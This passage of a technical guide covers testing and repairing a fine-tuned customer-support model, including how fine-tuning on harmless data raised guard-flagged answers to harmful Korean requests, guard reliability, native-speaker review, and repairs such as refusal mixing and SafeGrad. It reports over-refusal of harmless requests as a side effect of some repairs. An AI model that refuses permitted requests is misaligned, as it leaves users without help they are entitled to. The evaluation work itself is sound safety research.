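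In the main experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues, the flagged rate in Korean rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The researchers trained the model on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese, using three seeds. They then tested it on 291 harmful requests from MultiJail, a benchmark that has the same requests in several languages, and on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. One guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, labelled all the answers.

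| Language | In the training data | Harmful requests: parent's flagged rate | Change in flagged rate | Change in refusal rate | Harmless requests: change in flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 6.9% | +0.9 | −5.3 | +3.7 |
| Korean | Yes | 5.2% | +12.7 | −10.3 | +5.5 |
| Chinese | Yes | 8.6% | +4.4 | −8.1 | +7.5 |
| Swahili | No | 6.2% | +0.3 | −9.3 | +2.5 |

The Korean rise appeared with every seed (14.1, 10.3 and 13.7 points). Before running two of the three seeds, the researchers had registered the prediction that Korean would rise more than English.

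The change in English was not significant, but its 95% interval ran from −1.8 to +3.8 points, so even English would narrowly fail a non-inferiority test with the company's 3-point margin. English refusals also fell.

Poor Korean training data could have explained the result, since 7 of the 30 Korean examples the researchers checked had problems. So they trained again on only English and Chinese. The Korean flagged rate was 18.2%, 18.6% and 18.2%, almost the same as before. Training on 600 English examples and no other language still raised it by 8.0 points. That run is the closest to the company's plan to train on English dialogues, and it is a good reason to test Korean thoroughly.

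The guard also flagged a larger share of answers in other languages that were never in the training data, with increases of 11.7 points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese. On a different set of 200 harmful prompts, the flagged rate rose about as much in Chinese (11.8 points) as in Korean (10.5), so we can't conclude that Korean is unusually fragile.

How common a language is online doesn't seem to predict how vulnerable it is, either. In the study by Hawkins and colleagues, compliance in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models rose more in languages with *more* text online, contrary to what many people would guess. But the study covered nine languages, and its translations were weaker for the rarest ones, so I wouldn't assume that either common or rare languages are more vulnerable.

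### Scoring harmless prompts with the same guard

As the one-letter answers showed, a guard can flag more answers after fine-tuning even if they are no more harmful. Harmless prompts help to detect this, because if the guard responded only to harm, its flag rate on answers to those prompts should hardly change.

They did change. In Korean, the guard flagged 5.6% of the parent's answers to harmless prompts and 11.1% of the fine-tuned model's. If that whole increase came from the guard's reaction to style, and the same reaction affected the harmful prompts, the real rise in Korean would be

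$$12.7 - 5.5 = 7.2 \text{ points}$$

with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 12.4. So the Korean rise survives the correction. The Chinese one doesn't, since flags rose by 4.4 points on harmful prompts and by 7.5 on harmless ones.

The subtraction is only a rough guide. The guard flagged the parent's replies to harmful prompts slightly less often than its replies to harmless ones, probably because the parent refused most of the harmful prompts and refusals contain little to flag. The false-alarm rate therefore can't be the same for both kinds of prompt. Some of the new flags on harmless prompts could also be correct, though nobody has read those answers to check. XSTest's prompts sound dangerous, and a model that refuses less may say something unwise in reply.

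A guard can also miss harm, especially in languages it knows less well. The researchers labelled 30 answers per language without seeing the guard's verdicts. The guard agreed with them on 24 of 30 in Korean, exactly the 80% they had required, but on fewer than 80% in Swahili. They then took the Swahili answers the guard had passed, translated them into English and ran the guard again. The total flagged rate was 17.9% for the parent and 25% to 29% for the fine-tuned models. Nobody checked the translations, but the 0.3-point change in the table is not good evidence that Swahili was unaffected.

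### Having native speakers read the answers

The best way to check a guard is to have someone who reads the language well read the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Nikkumbh and colleagues arranged several such readings of Korean answers from the parent and from the model fine-tuned with seed 42, for which the guard's rise was 14.1 points.

| Reader | Prompts | Marked unsafe by the reader: parent → fine-tuned | Flagged by the guard, same prompts | Reader's estimate of the rise |
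|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the research team | 94 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 11 | Not detected (p = 0.22) |
| Same person, new prompts | 145 | 5 → 11 | 6 → 18 | Not detected (p = 0.070) |
| Outside reader A | 225 | 11 → 28 | 13 → 54 | 6.0 points |
| Outside reader B | 150 | 26 → 52 | 12 → 53 | 10.4 points |
| Outside reader C | 150 | 12 → 39 | 12 → 53 | 9.6 points |

All three outside readers, who were native speakers, found a real rise, roughly 40% to 75% as large as the guard's figure. The team member's two null results don't contradict them much, because both were rises of about 4 points on small samples. The team member and reader A also agreed on 370 of the 378 answers they both marked.

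Readers B and C differed in strictness, but each marked 26 or 27 more answers unsafe after fine-tuning than before. Comparing the two models largely cancels out a reader's strictness, as long as the reader applies the same standard to both. To check that they weren't marking the fine-tuned model's answers more harshly, both also read answers to 40 English prompts, and neither detected a change.

The researchers treat all the outside readings as exploratory. Reader A spent at most 7 to 9 seconds on each answer, and the team member could often guess the model from the answer's length. Still, all five readings agree on the direction, and it seems fairly safe to conclude that the guard exaggerated a real problem. The exaggeration wouldn't have changed a decision made with the company's 3-point margin. Reader A's estimate, the lowest of the three, has an interval from 2.9 to 8.9 points, so the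 model would fail on that reading too.

The estimates in the last column come from a sampling method that the company can copy. Most of the information is in the prompts where the guard's verdict changed, so the reader gets all of those and only a sample of the rest, and each sampled prompt then counts for several. With $N$ prompts in total, of which $N_u$ had unchanged verdicts and the reader saw $n_u$ of these,

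$$\text{rise} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{changed}} d_i + \frac{N_u}{n_u}\sum_{\text{sampled unchanged}} d_i\right)$$

where $d_i$ is +1 if the reader finds that the answer became unsafe, −1 if it became safe and 0 otherwise. Reader A's marks summed to +16 on the 53 changed prompts and +1 on 172 of the 238 unchanged ones, which gives $(16 + 1.4)/291$, or 6.0 points.

### A less clear result on another model

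The researchers repeated the experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The damage was worse as measured by the guard, and the Korean flagged rate rose from 19.2% to 40.3%. But the flagged rate on harmless Korean prompts also rose, from 4.0% to 17.1%, so more than half of the apparent damage could be the guard reacting to style.

The readers also disagreed. On 150 prompts, the team member marked 83 of the parent's answers and 84 of the fine-tuned model's as unsafe. On 75 of those prompts, reader A marked 9 of the parent's answers and 14 of the fine-tuned model's, which isn't a significant difference. On 50 of those 75, readers B and C did detect a rise, B from 9 to 20 and C from 7 to 15.

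Nikkumbh and colleagues call the rise likely but not established, which seems right. The team member is the outlier. Of the 100 answers that all four people read, the team member marked 57 as unsafe, while the others each marked 20 to 29. Reader A's result is in the same direction as B's and C's and may just have come from too few prompts. But a company that had hired only one reader could have reached either conclusion.

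### Checking the translations

Translation errors can distort the comparison, and they are more dangerous in answers than in prompts. A mistranslated prompt affects both models equally, so it mostly wastes a test item. But fine-tuning changes the answers, so the errors in translating them may change too.

Hawkins and colleagues had native speakers read all 440 harmful requests in each language and rewrite any whose meaning had shifted. They also checked 100 answers per language that a program had translated back into English. Between 91% and 99% of these translations were accurate in six languages, but only 74% were accurate in Irish and Tagalog. Reviewers also found wrong translations in 17% of a sample of the Irish training data, compared with 2% or less in the other languages, so the Irish results may reflect bad data more than the language itself.

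Public benchmarks need checking as well. Nikkumbh and colleagues checked 20 MultiJail requests and found that the meaning of one had drifted in Korean and of another in Chinese. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), native speakers rated machine translations of test questions, and items that scored 1 or 2 were dropped. If a test is already short, it is better to rewrite poor translations than to drop them. The company avoids the riskier step if its guard reads Korean directly, as Qwen3Guard does.

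### Knowledge tests in other languages

Many multilingual knowledge tests are translations of MMLU, whose questions come from an English-speaking, largely American setting. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a translated test can replace one written in the target language, by running 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian.

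Strong models do well on almost everything, so a simple correlation between two tests proves little. The researchers predicted each model's score on the native test from its size and its reading comprehension in the language, then checked whether adding its score on the translated one improved the prediction. For Swedish university entrance and professional exams, the translated score explained another 12.8% of the variation between models. For questions about Swedish people and events, it did not significantly improve the prediction (p = 0.242). This may be partly because that was the only test where models had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

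The study compared different models, not one model before and after training, but its lesson probably applies to that case too. A translated test can show whether the model still answers chemistry questions correctly in Korean, but not whether it can still answer questions about Korean holidays or consumer law.

Size matters too. Assuming that 15% of verdicts differ between the parent and the fine-tuned model, the earlier formula gives these smallest detectable changes.

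| Benchmark | Content | Questions per language | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | MMLU, translated | 14,042 | 0.9 points |
| INCLUDE | Local exam questions | 224 in Estonian, 534 in Lithuanian | 7.2 and 4.7 points |
| MSQA | Short factual questions from local sources | About 97 | 11 points |

*MSQA* (2026), the most recent of these, is a good test of local knowledge. It was built to compare models on cultural knowledge, and its 1,064 questions in 11 language groups are too few to detect a modest loss in one language.

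The company's plan has 1,000 questions written in Korean, which suits its purpose. Adding the same 1,000 MMMLU questions in both Korean and English would also be worthwhile. If the English score holds and the Korean score falls, the model probably still has the knowledge but has become worse at using it in Korean.

### Answering in the user's language

A correct answer in English is of little use to a customer who reads only Korean. After Tang and colleagues trained their nutrition models on English data, the models almost entirely stopped replying in the user's language. Other kinds of English-only training can have similar effects. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2 in English to forget certain facts. It then answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question, though Llama 2 didn't. The scoring compared each answer with a reference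 text, so Qwen2's scores fell to zero in most languages, which looked like successful forgetting.

Hawkins and colleagues noticed the reverse problem in a few cases, where models tuned in another language answered English requests in that language. This happened more often with the smaller models.

Measuring this is cheap. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) describes three levels of detail:

- the share of tokens in the wrong script, judged by their Unicode characters
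- the share of lines in the wrong language, judged by a language identification program
- the share of whole answers in the wrong language, judged by the same program

The token count would be misleading on its own for Korean support answers, since a good answer may contain product names and order codes in Latin letters. It would be useless for telling Portuguese from English, because they share an alphabet. Whole answers are the best basis for the pass mark, and the line count can catch answers that switch language halfway.

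A test for unwanted language switching also needs prompts where switching would be wrong. *TLPO* (2026), which trains models to stay in the right language, tests them on about 420 instruction-following prompts in each of four languages, including Korean. It leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for a different language.

Results should report the language a model uses separately from its accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's model reasoned in Greek as intended but scored only 56.2% on Greek questions. In 70.2% of its answers, it left out the line that the scoring script searches for.

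### When translation models forget

The most controlled evidence on how a model loses a language comes from machine translation. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned models of 0.2 to 8 billion parameters on some language pairs and tested them on others.

With 12,000 sentences per language pair, most scores hardly changed. With 120,000, the models began to get worse, especially at translating into languages missing from the training data, and with 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. Larger models lost less performance than smaller ones. LoRA did not clearly reduce forgetting, although it did in the programming experiments by Biderman and colleagues. Liu and Niehues suggest that translation is already familiar to these models, so even full fine-tuning changes them less.

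How the prompt named the target language also mattered. One version of Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained with ordinary instructions to translate into a given language, and another with only a special token for the language. On English to Indonesian, a pair missing from the training data, the version trained with instructions scored 80.9 on COMET, a measure of translation quality, and the version trained with tokens scored 72.1. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 71.6 before this training.

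The most instructive failure happened with little training data. Researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 117,000 sentence pairs, each with English on one side, then asked it to translate between two of the other languages, such as German to Czech.

| Llama-3-8B | Output in the right language | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.1% | 63.8 |
| Trained with English instructions | 22.1% | 57.2 |
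| Trained with instructions in the target language | 82.0% | 70.9 |

In training, German input had always led to English output, and the model apparently learned to rely on that association rather than the instruction. It could still translate into Czech, as its performance with Czech instructions shows.

The company's 2,000 dialogues are far too few to cause the kind of forgetting that came with millions of sentences. But they could teach the model a similar false association, because every support question in them gets an English answer. Refusals seem much easier to weaken than language ability, since 600 English examples weakened them in Korean.

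### What to add to the company's plan

The plan already tests harmful requests, knowledge and warranty answers in Korean, but it has no way to check the guard in Korean. The company should translate its 500 harmless requests into Korean, apply the same 4-point margin for refusals as in English, and run the guard on both models' answers. Checking the translations at two minutes each takes about 17 hours and costs roughly $830.

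The 12.5 hours set aside for reading would cover about 250 pairs of answers. They are best used on Korean, where the guard matched human labels less closely than in English. If 9.3% of verdicts on the 1,400 Korean requests change, the reader can check all 130 of those pairs and 120 of the remaining 1,270. Each of those 120 pairs then represents more than ten, so one newly unsafe answer among them adds about 0.8 points to the estimate. Two readers would be much better than one. Whoever prepares the sheet should shuffle the answers, hide the model names and repeat about 20 answers to see whether the reader marks them the same way.

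The reading is mainly meant to catch harm that the guard misses and to show how large a rise really is. The team shouldn't use it to pass a model that fails the guard's test unless they wrote down a rule allowing this beforehand.

The team can test the reply language without new questions by running a language identifier over the 400 Korean warranty answers, generated with the product's real system prompt. If about 2% of the identifier's verdicts change, 400 answers are enough for a margin of 2 percentage points.

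If anyone on the internet can use the assistant, it needs testing in more than its customers' languages, because an attacker can write in any language the model understands. MultiJail's requests are already available in ten languages, so running them takes little effort. A large rise in flagged Thai responses would be worth having someone read them, but the lack of a rise would mean little until someone had checked how accurate the guard is in Thai.

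## Finding the cause of a drop and repairing it

Suppose the support model fails two parts of the suite. Its MMLU-Pro score has fallen by 6 points, and the share of its answers to harmful requests in Korean that the guard flags has risen by 9 points. Retraining immediately might not help, because a faulty scoring script, a newly learned behavior and lost knowledge need different remedies. The team should start with the causes that are easiest to test.

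The table shows what each cause might look like. In every row except the refusal row, the task is to name the gas plants take in and end with the letter of the right option, B.

| Possible cause | What the fine-tuned model writes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Broken answer extraction or template | "Carbon dioxide", with no letter | Count and read the answers the script couldn't parse |
| Answer forced into the training format | "Happy to help! What's your order number?" | Use a neutral prompt with a few solved examples |
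| Changed refusal habit | Instructions, where the parent declined a harmful request | Tell the model explicitly to decline such requests |
| Knowledge present but not elicited | "Answer: A" | Solved examples, option probabilities, brief retraining |
| Knowledge lost | "Answer: A" | The same tests, none of which restores the score |

### Rule out the script and the template

The team should print and compare the exact text that each model received. A fine-tuning tool can save a slightly different chat template with the new model, so the prompts differ even though the settings look the same.

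Next, it should count the answers from which the script extracted nothing. These count as wrong, so if the measured drop is $D$ and the shares of unread answers are $m_{\text{parent}}$ and $m_{\text{tuned}}$, the true drop lies between

$$D - m_{\text{tuned}} \quad\text{and}\quad D + m_{\text{parent}}$$

If the script cannot read 1% of the parent's answers and 7% of the support model's, a measured 6-point drop could be anything from a 1-point gain to a 7-point loss. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models respond to compressed text, the study's script could read only 49% of Gemma-4-E4B's ordinary answers on one science test, and 39 points more when the model wrote briefly. The study does not report accuracy gains where the script read less than 95% of the baseline answers. That threshold is too loose for a company with margins of 2 to 4 points. The company should read every unparsed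 answer or have another model extract them.

Unparsed answers from small models are often endless repetitions. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) found that in about a fifth of the failed outputs from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the script couldn't find any structured answer, mostly because of endless repetition. For 14-billion-parameter models, the share was 2.4%. The team should still count these answers as failures, because repetition is a real fault in the model.

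Scripts can also fail in only some languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available script for maths answers that requires a full stop before the decimals, which is wrong for French and German.

### Check for new habits

If the script works, someone should read about 30 answers that went from right to wrong. A model stuck in its training format is usually easy to recognise. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 medical consultations, then asked it how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record. The model repeated a stock sentence about regulations instead of helping or refusing.

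Shorter answers can be a less obvious form of the same habit. Qwen-2-7B lost 6.5 points on MATH after training on synthetic problems, and *Synthesis by Design* noted that the original model had written longer solutions and used more background knowledge. Asking the fine-tuned model to recall the relevant facts before it answers would test whether brevity is the cause.

A simple test for refusals is to add an instruction to decline dangerous requests. If the flagged rate returns to the parent's level, the model can still refuse but no longer does so by default. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested this by finding the direction in the model's internal states that is associated with refusing and adding it back to the fine-tuned model. The flagged rate on 80 Korean prompts fell from 21.2% to 1.2%, but the model then refused 25% of harmless requests. The model could therefore still refuse, but this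 intervention is too blunt to show how fine-tuning had weakened that ability.

### Tell hidden knowledge from lost knowledge

When the format is right but the answer is wrong, a different prompt may still bring out the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues saw programming models bury their answers in code, and putting a few solved examples in the prompt helped. If the probability of each option is scored instead, as the company already does for MMLU-Pro, the model doesn't have to write an answer.

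If neither raises the score, brief retraining is a stronger test. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then retrained it on half of the old task's data and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy recovered even though the retraining data didn't contain the test answers, so the model must have retained them.

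The company can repeat this by training a throwaway copy of the support model on 300 MMLU-Pro questions that aren't in its test. It should train the parent the same way, since the parent's score may rise too. If the two models then score the same, the support model had kept its knowledge. If a gap remains, the support model has probably lost some knowledge, although another prompt might still recover it.

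### Scaled and random updates

Nikkumbh and colleagues also tested whether the rise in flagged Korean answers was just a side effect of changing the weights a lot. If $\Delta$ is the change that fine-tuning made, a model with a fraction $s$ of it has the weights

$$\theta_s = \theta_{\text{parent}} + s\,\Delta$$

They built models with $s$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 without further training. They also built two models with random updates as large as the real one in every part of the network. The last column shows the change in the rating of general answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. The parent scored 6.32.

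| Update | Korean flagged rate | English flagged rate | General rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | +3.8 | −1.4 | −0.08 |
| One half | +5.5 | −1.4 | −0.24 |
| Three quarters | +9.3 | +1.0 | −0.32 |
| Full | +14.1 | 0.0 | −0.38 |
| Random, first draw | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.02 |
| Random, second draw | −0.3 | −1.4 | +0.04 |

The random updates left the Korean rate about the same, so the size of the update can't explain the rise, and its direction matters.

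This doesn't prove that fine-tuning damaged refusals in particular, because the random updates didn't lower the general rating either. We would expect random updates to a large network to do little harm. A random change to a matrix with 4 million entries typically has only about 1/2,000 of its length along any one direction, so little of it lies along the directions that matter. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, as with the recipe model in the company's plan, is a better control because it also changes the weights systematically.

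The quarter update caused 27% of the full update's rise in the Korean rate and 21% of its fall in the rating, so both effects shrank by similar proportions. It therefore doesn't clearly show refusals weakening before general ability, even though the Korean rate rose with no detected fall in the rating. Over three seeds, the quarter update raised the Korean rate by 4.0 points. After subtracting the guard's change on harmless prompts, the rise was 3.2 points, with an interval from −0.2 to +6.9.

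Scaling is still a useful experiment for the company. It takes minutes and would show whether the model can keep most of what it learned about support while losing less of its other abilities.

### Smaller updates and learning-rate schedules

If training caused the drop, the simplest repair is to retrain more gently. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* compares several ways of doing this on a narrow, synthetic dataset of question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Its general tests cover common sense, knowledge and instruction following.

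| Method | Qwen3-4B: new task | General tests | Llama-3-8B: new task | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 53.5% | | 52.8% | |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Equal merge with the parent | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

A small learning rate prevented most of the forgetting but also much of the learning. Part of the problem may be that training stopped after at most five epochs. Marek and colleagues found that a lower rate needs proportionally more steps to reach the same result.

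FINCH, the method that the paper proposes, changes the learning rate during training instead. The researchers prove, for plain gradient descent, that the forgetting in one step is bounded by a quantity that grows with the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. They therefore lower the rate when the loss is high:

$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}_i + \varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

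Here $\bar{L}_i$ is a running average of the loss, $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and $\eta_{\max}$ caps the rate. At a loss of 4, the rate is half what it is at a loss of 1. Across two models and three tasks, the drops on general tests totaled 3.9 points with FINCH and 61.9 with standard fine-tuning.

The method adds almost no computation, though the team has to search for a good $\eta_{\text{base}}$. It's less clear that it would help the support model. The researchers chose tasks on which the parent did badly, so the loss started high. The parent probably already predicts support dialogues written by a larger model fairly well, which would leave the schedule less to correct. The study also didn't test refusals.

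Gentler training settings did little to preserve refusals in the experiments by Nikkumbh and colleagues. Halving the learning rate reduced the rise in the Korean flagged rate only from 14.1 to 13.1 points. Halving the number of epochs increased the rise to 21.0 points, while doubling the number reduced it to 11.3. Each figure comes from one training run, so the results don't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that less training is safer.

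### Does LoRA protect against forgetting?

The evidence conflicts partly because studies compare models that have learned different amounts. The strongest result in LoRA's favour comes from *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trained BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA's final accuracy was lower (59.5% against 64.5%) even though it forgot almost nothing, so it must have learned much less to begin with.

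*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning after both have learned the same amount. On MMLU, each method taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the answers to 168 questions it had got wrong. The fully fine-tuned model forgot 21.4% of the answers it had got right, and the LoRA model forgot 20.1%. On medical questions, the LoRA model forgot slightly more, 50.4% against 46.5%. The study used plain gradient descent with the same learning rate for both methods, which few teams would do.

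In the table above, by contrast, LoRA learned nearly as much as standard fine-tuning and forgot less. When Marek and colleagues tested a 205-million-parameter model, LoRA learned less and forgot more. The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* points out that Biderman and colleagues compared the methods only at the rate that was best for learning the new task.

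A team using a lightweight fine-tuning method has little reason to switch from LoRA to another. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six such methods, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. But switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA may not repair the drop, so the company should compare how much the model forgets under each method when both perform equally well on support dialogues.

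### Replay

Replay gives the model a reason to keep its old behaviour. Marek and colleagues add a second term to the training goal:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{parent}} \,\|\, p_{\theta}\right)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the parent's on a set of replay texts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

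The original training text is rarely available, but the parent model can generate a substitute. When the researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a text, it produced passages like those it was trained on, such as an account of the origins of the Cinderella story and the start of a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With the KL term, its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. Text from another model's training data worked just as well.

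However, replay with ordinary next-token training on the other model's text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn another unfamiliar kind of text. The KL term only trains it to match what the parent would have predicted.

In this design, each batch of new data comes with a batch of replay text, so a training step takes at least twice as much compute. Replay also allows a higher learning rate, which can make up for some of the extra compute. The study didn't measure refusals or other languages. Text that resembles web pages contains few refusals, so this kind of replay will probably protect knowledge better than safety.

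### Mixing in refusals or using SafeGrad

For a change in refusals, the team can replay refusals. Nikkumbh and colleagues gave the parent 72 harmful prompts from MultiJail that weren't in their test. They kept the 47 answers that the guard labelled as safe refusals, in English, Korean and Chinese. They then tried two ways of using them:

- **Mixing** adds the refusals to the ordinary training data. The main version used five copies of each, or 235 extra examples alongside 1,800.
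- **SafeGrad** uses them at every training step to compute a second gradient $g_s$, the direction that best preserves the refusals. If the task gradient $g$ conflicts with it, so that $g \cdot g_s < 0$, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s$$

Mixing lengthened training by about 9% in one run, and SafeGrad lengthened it by about 14%. The table gives the results for the two seeds the researchers use to compare the two methods.

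| Model | Korean flagged rate | English over-refusal | General rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 5.2% | 9.6% | 6.32 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.5%, 18.9% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 5.85, 5.88 |
| SafeGrad | 8.2%, 9.6% | 8.8%, 10.8% | 5.86, 5.87 |
| Mixing, one copy | 8.6%, 8.2% | 14.4%, 15.2% | 5.88, 5.92 |
| Mixing, five copies | 6.2%, 6.2% | 15.2%, 14.8% | 5.92, 5.84 |

With five copies, mixing brought the Korean flagged rate down to about 6%, compared with 8% to 10% for SafeGrad. But the model then refused about 15% of harmless English requests, compared with 9% to 11% with SafeGrad. Neither repair meets the company's margins. Mixing raises English over-refusal by about 5 points (the limit is 4), and SafeGrad leaves the Korean flagged rate nearly 4 points above the parent's (the limit is 3). Neither repair restored the general rating.

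SafeGrad's low over-refusal may not carry over to other models. Granite 4.1 3B models repaired with it refused 22% to 25% of harmless English requests, while the parent refused 9.6%. Mixing's advantage in Korean is also uncertain. Nobody read the repaired models' answers, and the guard may be rating answers as safe because they contain the explicit refusal phrases that mixing teaches.

The company could try mixing refusals with the parent's answers to harmless requests that sound alarming, which would show the model when to refuse and when to help. None of these studies tested that combination, but it takes little more work than mixing in refusals alone.

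### Merging with the parent

Merging averages the parent's weights with the fine-tuned model's. The linear version is

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{parent}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

which is the scaled update again, with $\alpha$ in place of $s$. It takes minutes and needs no training data. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026), which merges a clinical model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also describes a spherical version. This follows a curve between the two sets of weights, to avoid shrinking them as a plain average can.

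*Model Merging* (2026) cites models for animal sounds and for robotics that regained their ability to follow instructions in this way, but notes that this use of merging has been studied less systematically than others. Other results are discouraging. When Harmon and colleagues merged three 7-billion-parameter models with their starting checkpoints, one improved slightly. The other two got worse even with a small share of the old weights, one of them severely. *CFA* (2026) tested nine merging proportions on a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to navigate, and merging scored more than 15 points below another method on the navigation task.

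The equal merge in the FINCH comparison did worse still, losing more on general tests than the unmerged models, including 37.8 points on IFEval for Qwen3-4B and 50.0 for Llama-3-8B. One possible reason is that the researchers tuned each method for the best score on the new task. Because an equal merge halves the update, tuning this way would favour a very aggressive fine-tune, and the midpoint between that model and its parent might work badly.

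Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models had moved too far from their starting points. This distance would also explain why scaling worked smoothly for Nikkumbh and colleagues, whose LoRA run lasted only 171 steps. The support model's training was similarly short, so merging is worth trying on it.

### Repairing a finished model

Some repairs change only what the fine-tuning damaged. One family of methods takes the difference in weights between a model with extra safety training and the same model without it, then adds a multiple of that difference to the fine-tuned weights. Seth and colleagues tried this on their medical model, whose refusal rate on HarmBench had fallen from 87.0% to 57.5%. SafeMerge, which adjusts only selected layers, took 4.3 seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0% without lowering the medical score.

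The patch's strength must be calibrated. When a simpler patch was applied at full strength, the refusal rate collapsed to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. The method also requires a safety-trained reference model with the same architecture, which a small team may have to make itself.

For general ability, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, attach a small correcting network to the fine-tuned model. To avoid training a new one each time, they:

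1. fine-tune nine models from the same parent on different tasks and train a correcting network for each
2. train another network to predict the right correction from how a model's internal states differ from the parent's
3. run a new fine-tuned model on 150 general prompts and generate its correction

The correcting network also adjusts the strength of its correction for each prompt, so it can avoid interfering with the specialised task. It adds about 0.13% to the number of parameters and runs for every token. The repaired models reached 93.4% of their parent models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on the specialised tasks.

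The average makes the method look better than it is. After training to classify legal text, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 56.1% to 22.0%, and the repair raised it only to 34.8%. On one multiple-choice test, the repaired model scored 65.4%, while the parent had scored 51.4%. Recovery can't explain a score above the parent's, which suggests that the labelled examples used to train the corrections taught the model something new. Preparing nine other fine-tuned models would also make little sense for a company that has only one. The SFT-as-context method, in which the parent rewrites the fine-tuned model's answers, needs less preparation but uses a second model for every request.

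### Retest on new items

A repaired model has to pass the whole suite again, because a repair can cause its own regressions, as mixing did when it increased over-refusal. The rerun also needs new questions.

Nikkumbh and colleagues took their 47 refusals from MultiJail, the benchmark they also used for scoring. None of the 72 source prompts was in the test, but prompts from one benchmark resemble each other, so the repaired models may have learned to recognise the style. The researchers therefore also tested the models on the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, where plain fine-tuning had raised the Korean flagged rate by 10.5 points. Mixing lowered it by 8.5 points and SafeGrad by 7.2, so most of the benefit carried over. The gap between the two repairs was 1.3 points, compared with 2.4 on MultiJail over the same three seeds.

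Choosing between repairs creates a further problem. A model whose flagged rate has truly risen by 3 points has a 5% chance of passing the company's test. If the team tries ten such models on the same prompts and ships whichever passes, the chance that at least one gets through could reach

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

It would be somewhat lower in practice, since the models come from the same parent model and are scored on the same test. Reading the failures and adding training examples to fix them makes the problem worse, because the score on those prompts then improves whether or not the score on others does.

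The new items should include some from the product's own field. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%. A repair raised the rate to 93.5%, above the parent model's. But on questions designed to provoke unfair lending, 91.7% of the repaired model's answers still justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion, compared with 66.7% of the parent's.

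The team can use the items that revealed the support model's failure to diagnose it and compare repairs, but the final test needs items the team has never used. About 640 new harmful requests are enough for a 3-point margin, and checking their Korean translations would take 21 hours and cost about $1,070. MMLU-Pro has about 9,000 questions left after the first sample of 3,000. IFEval has no unused items, so the team would have to write new combinations of instructions that a program can check. If the repaired model fails the new test and the team studies those failures to improve it, the next version will need another unused set.

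## What a passed check does and does not show

If the repaired support model passes every part of the suite on new items, the company can say that the drop from the parent model is probably smaller than the margin on similar questions, in the same languages and with the same prompts and settings.

If a non-inferiority test has a 5% risk of passing a damaged model, the share of passing models that are damaged can be higher or lower than 5%, because it also depends on how often fine-tuning causes damage. For example, a test might pass 80% of undamaged models and 5% of damaged ones. If 20 of 100 fine-tuned models are damaged, 64 undamaged models and 1 damaged one pass, so less than 2% of the models that pass are damaged. If 80 are damaged, 16 undamaged models and 4 damaged ones pass, so 20% of the models that pass are damaged.

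People often read much more into a pass than this.

### "The model is safe"

A before-and-after check only compares the fine-tuned model with its parent. If the guard flags 10% of each model's answers to harmful requests, the fine-tuned model passes, but neither model is safe in any ordinary sense.

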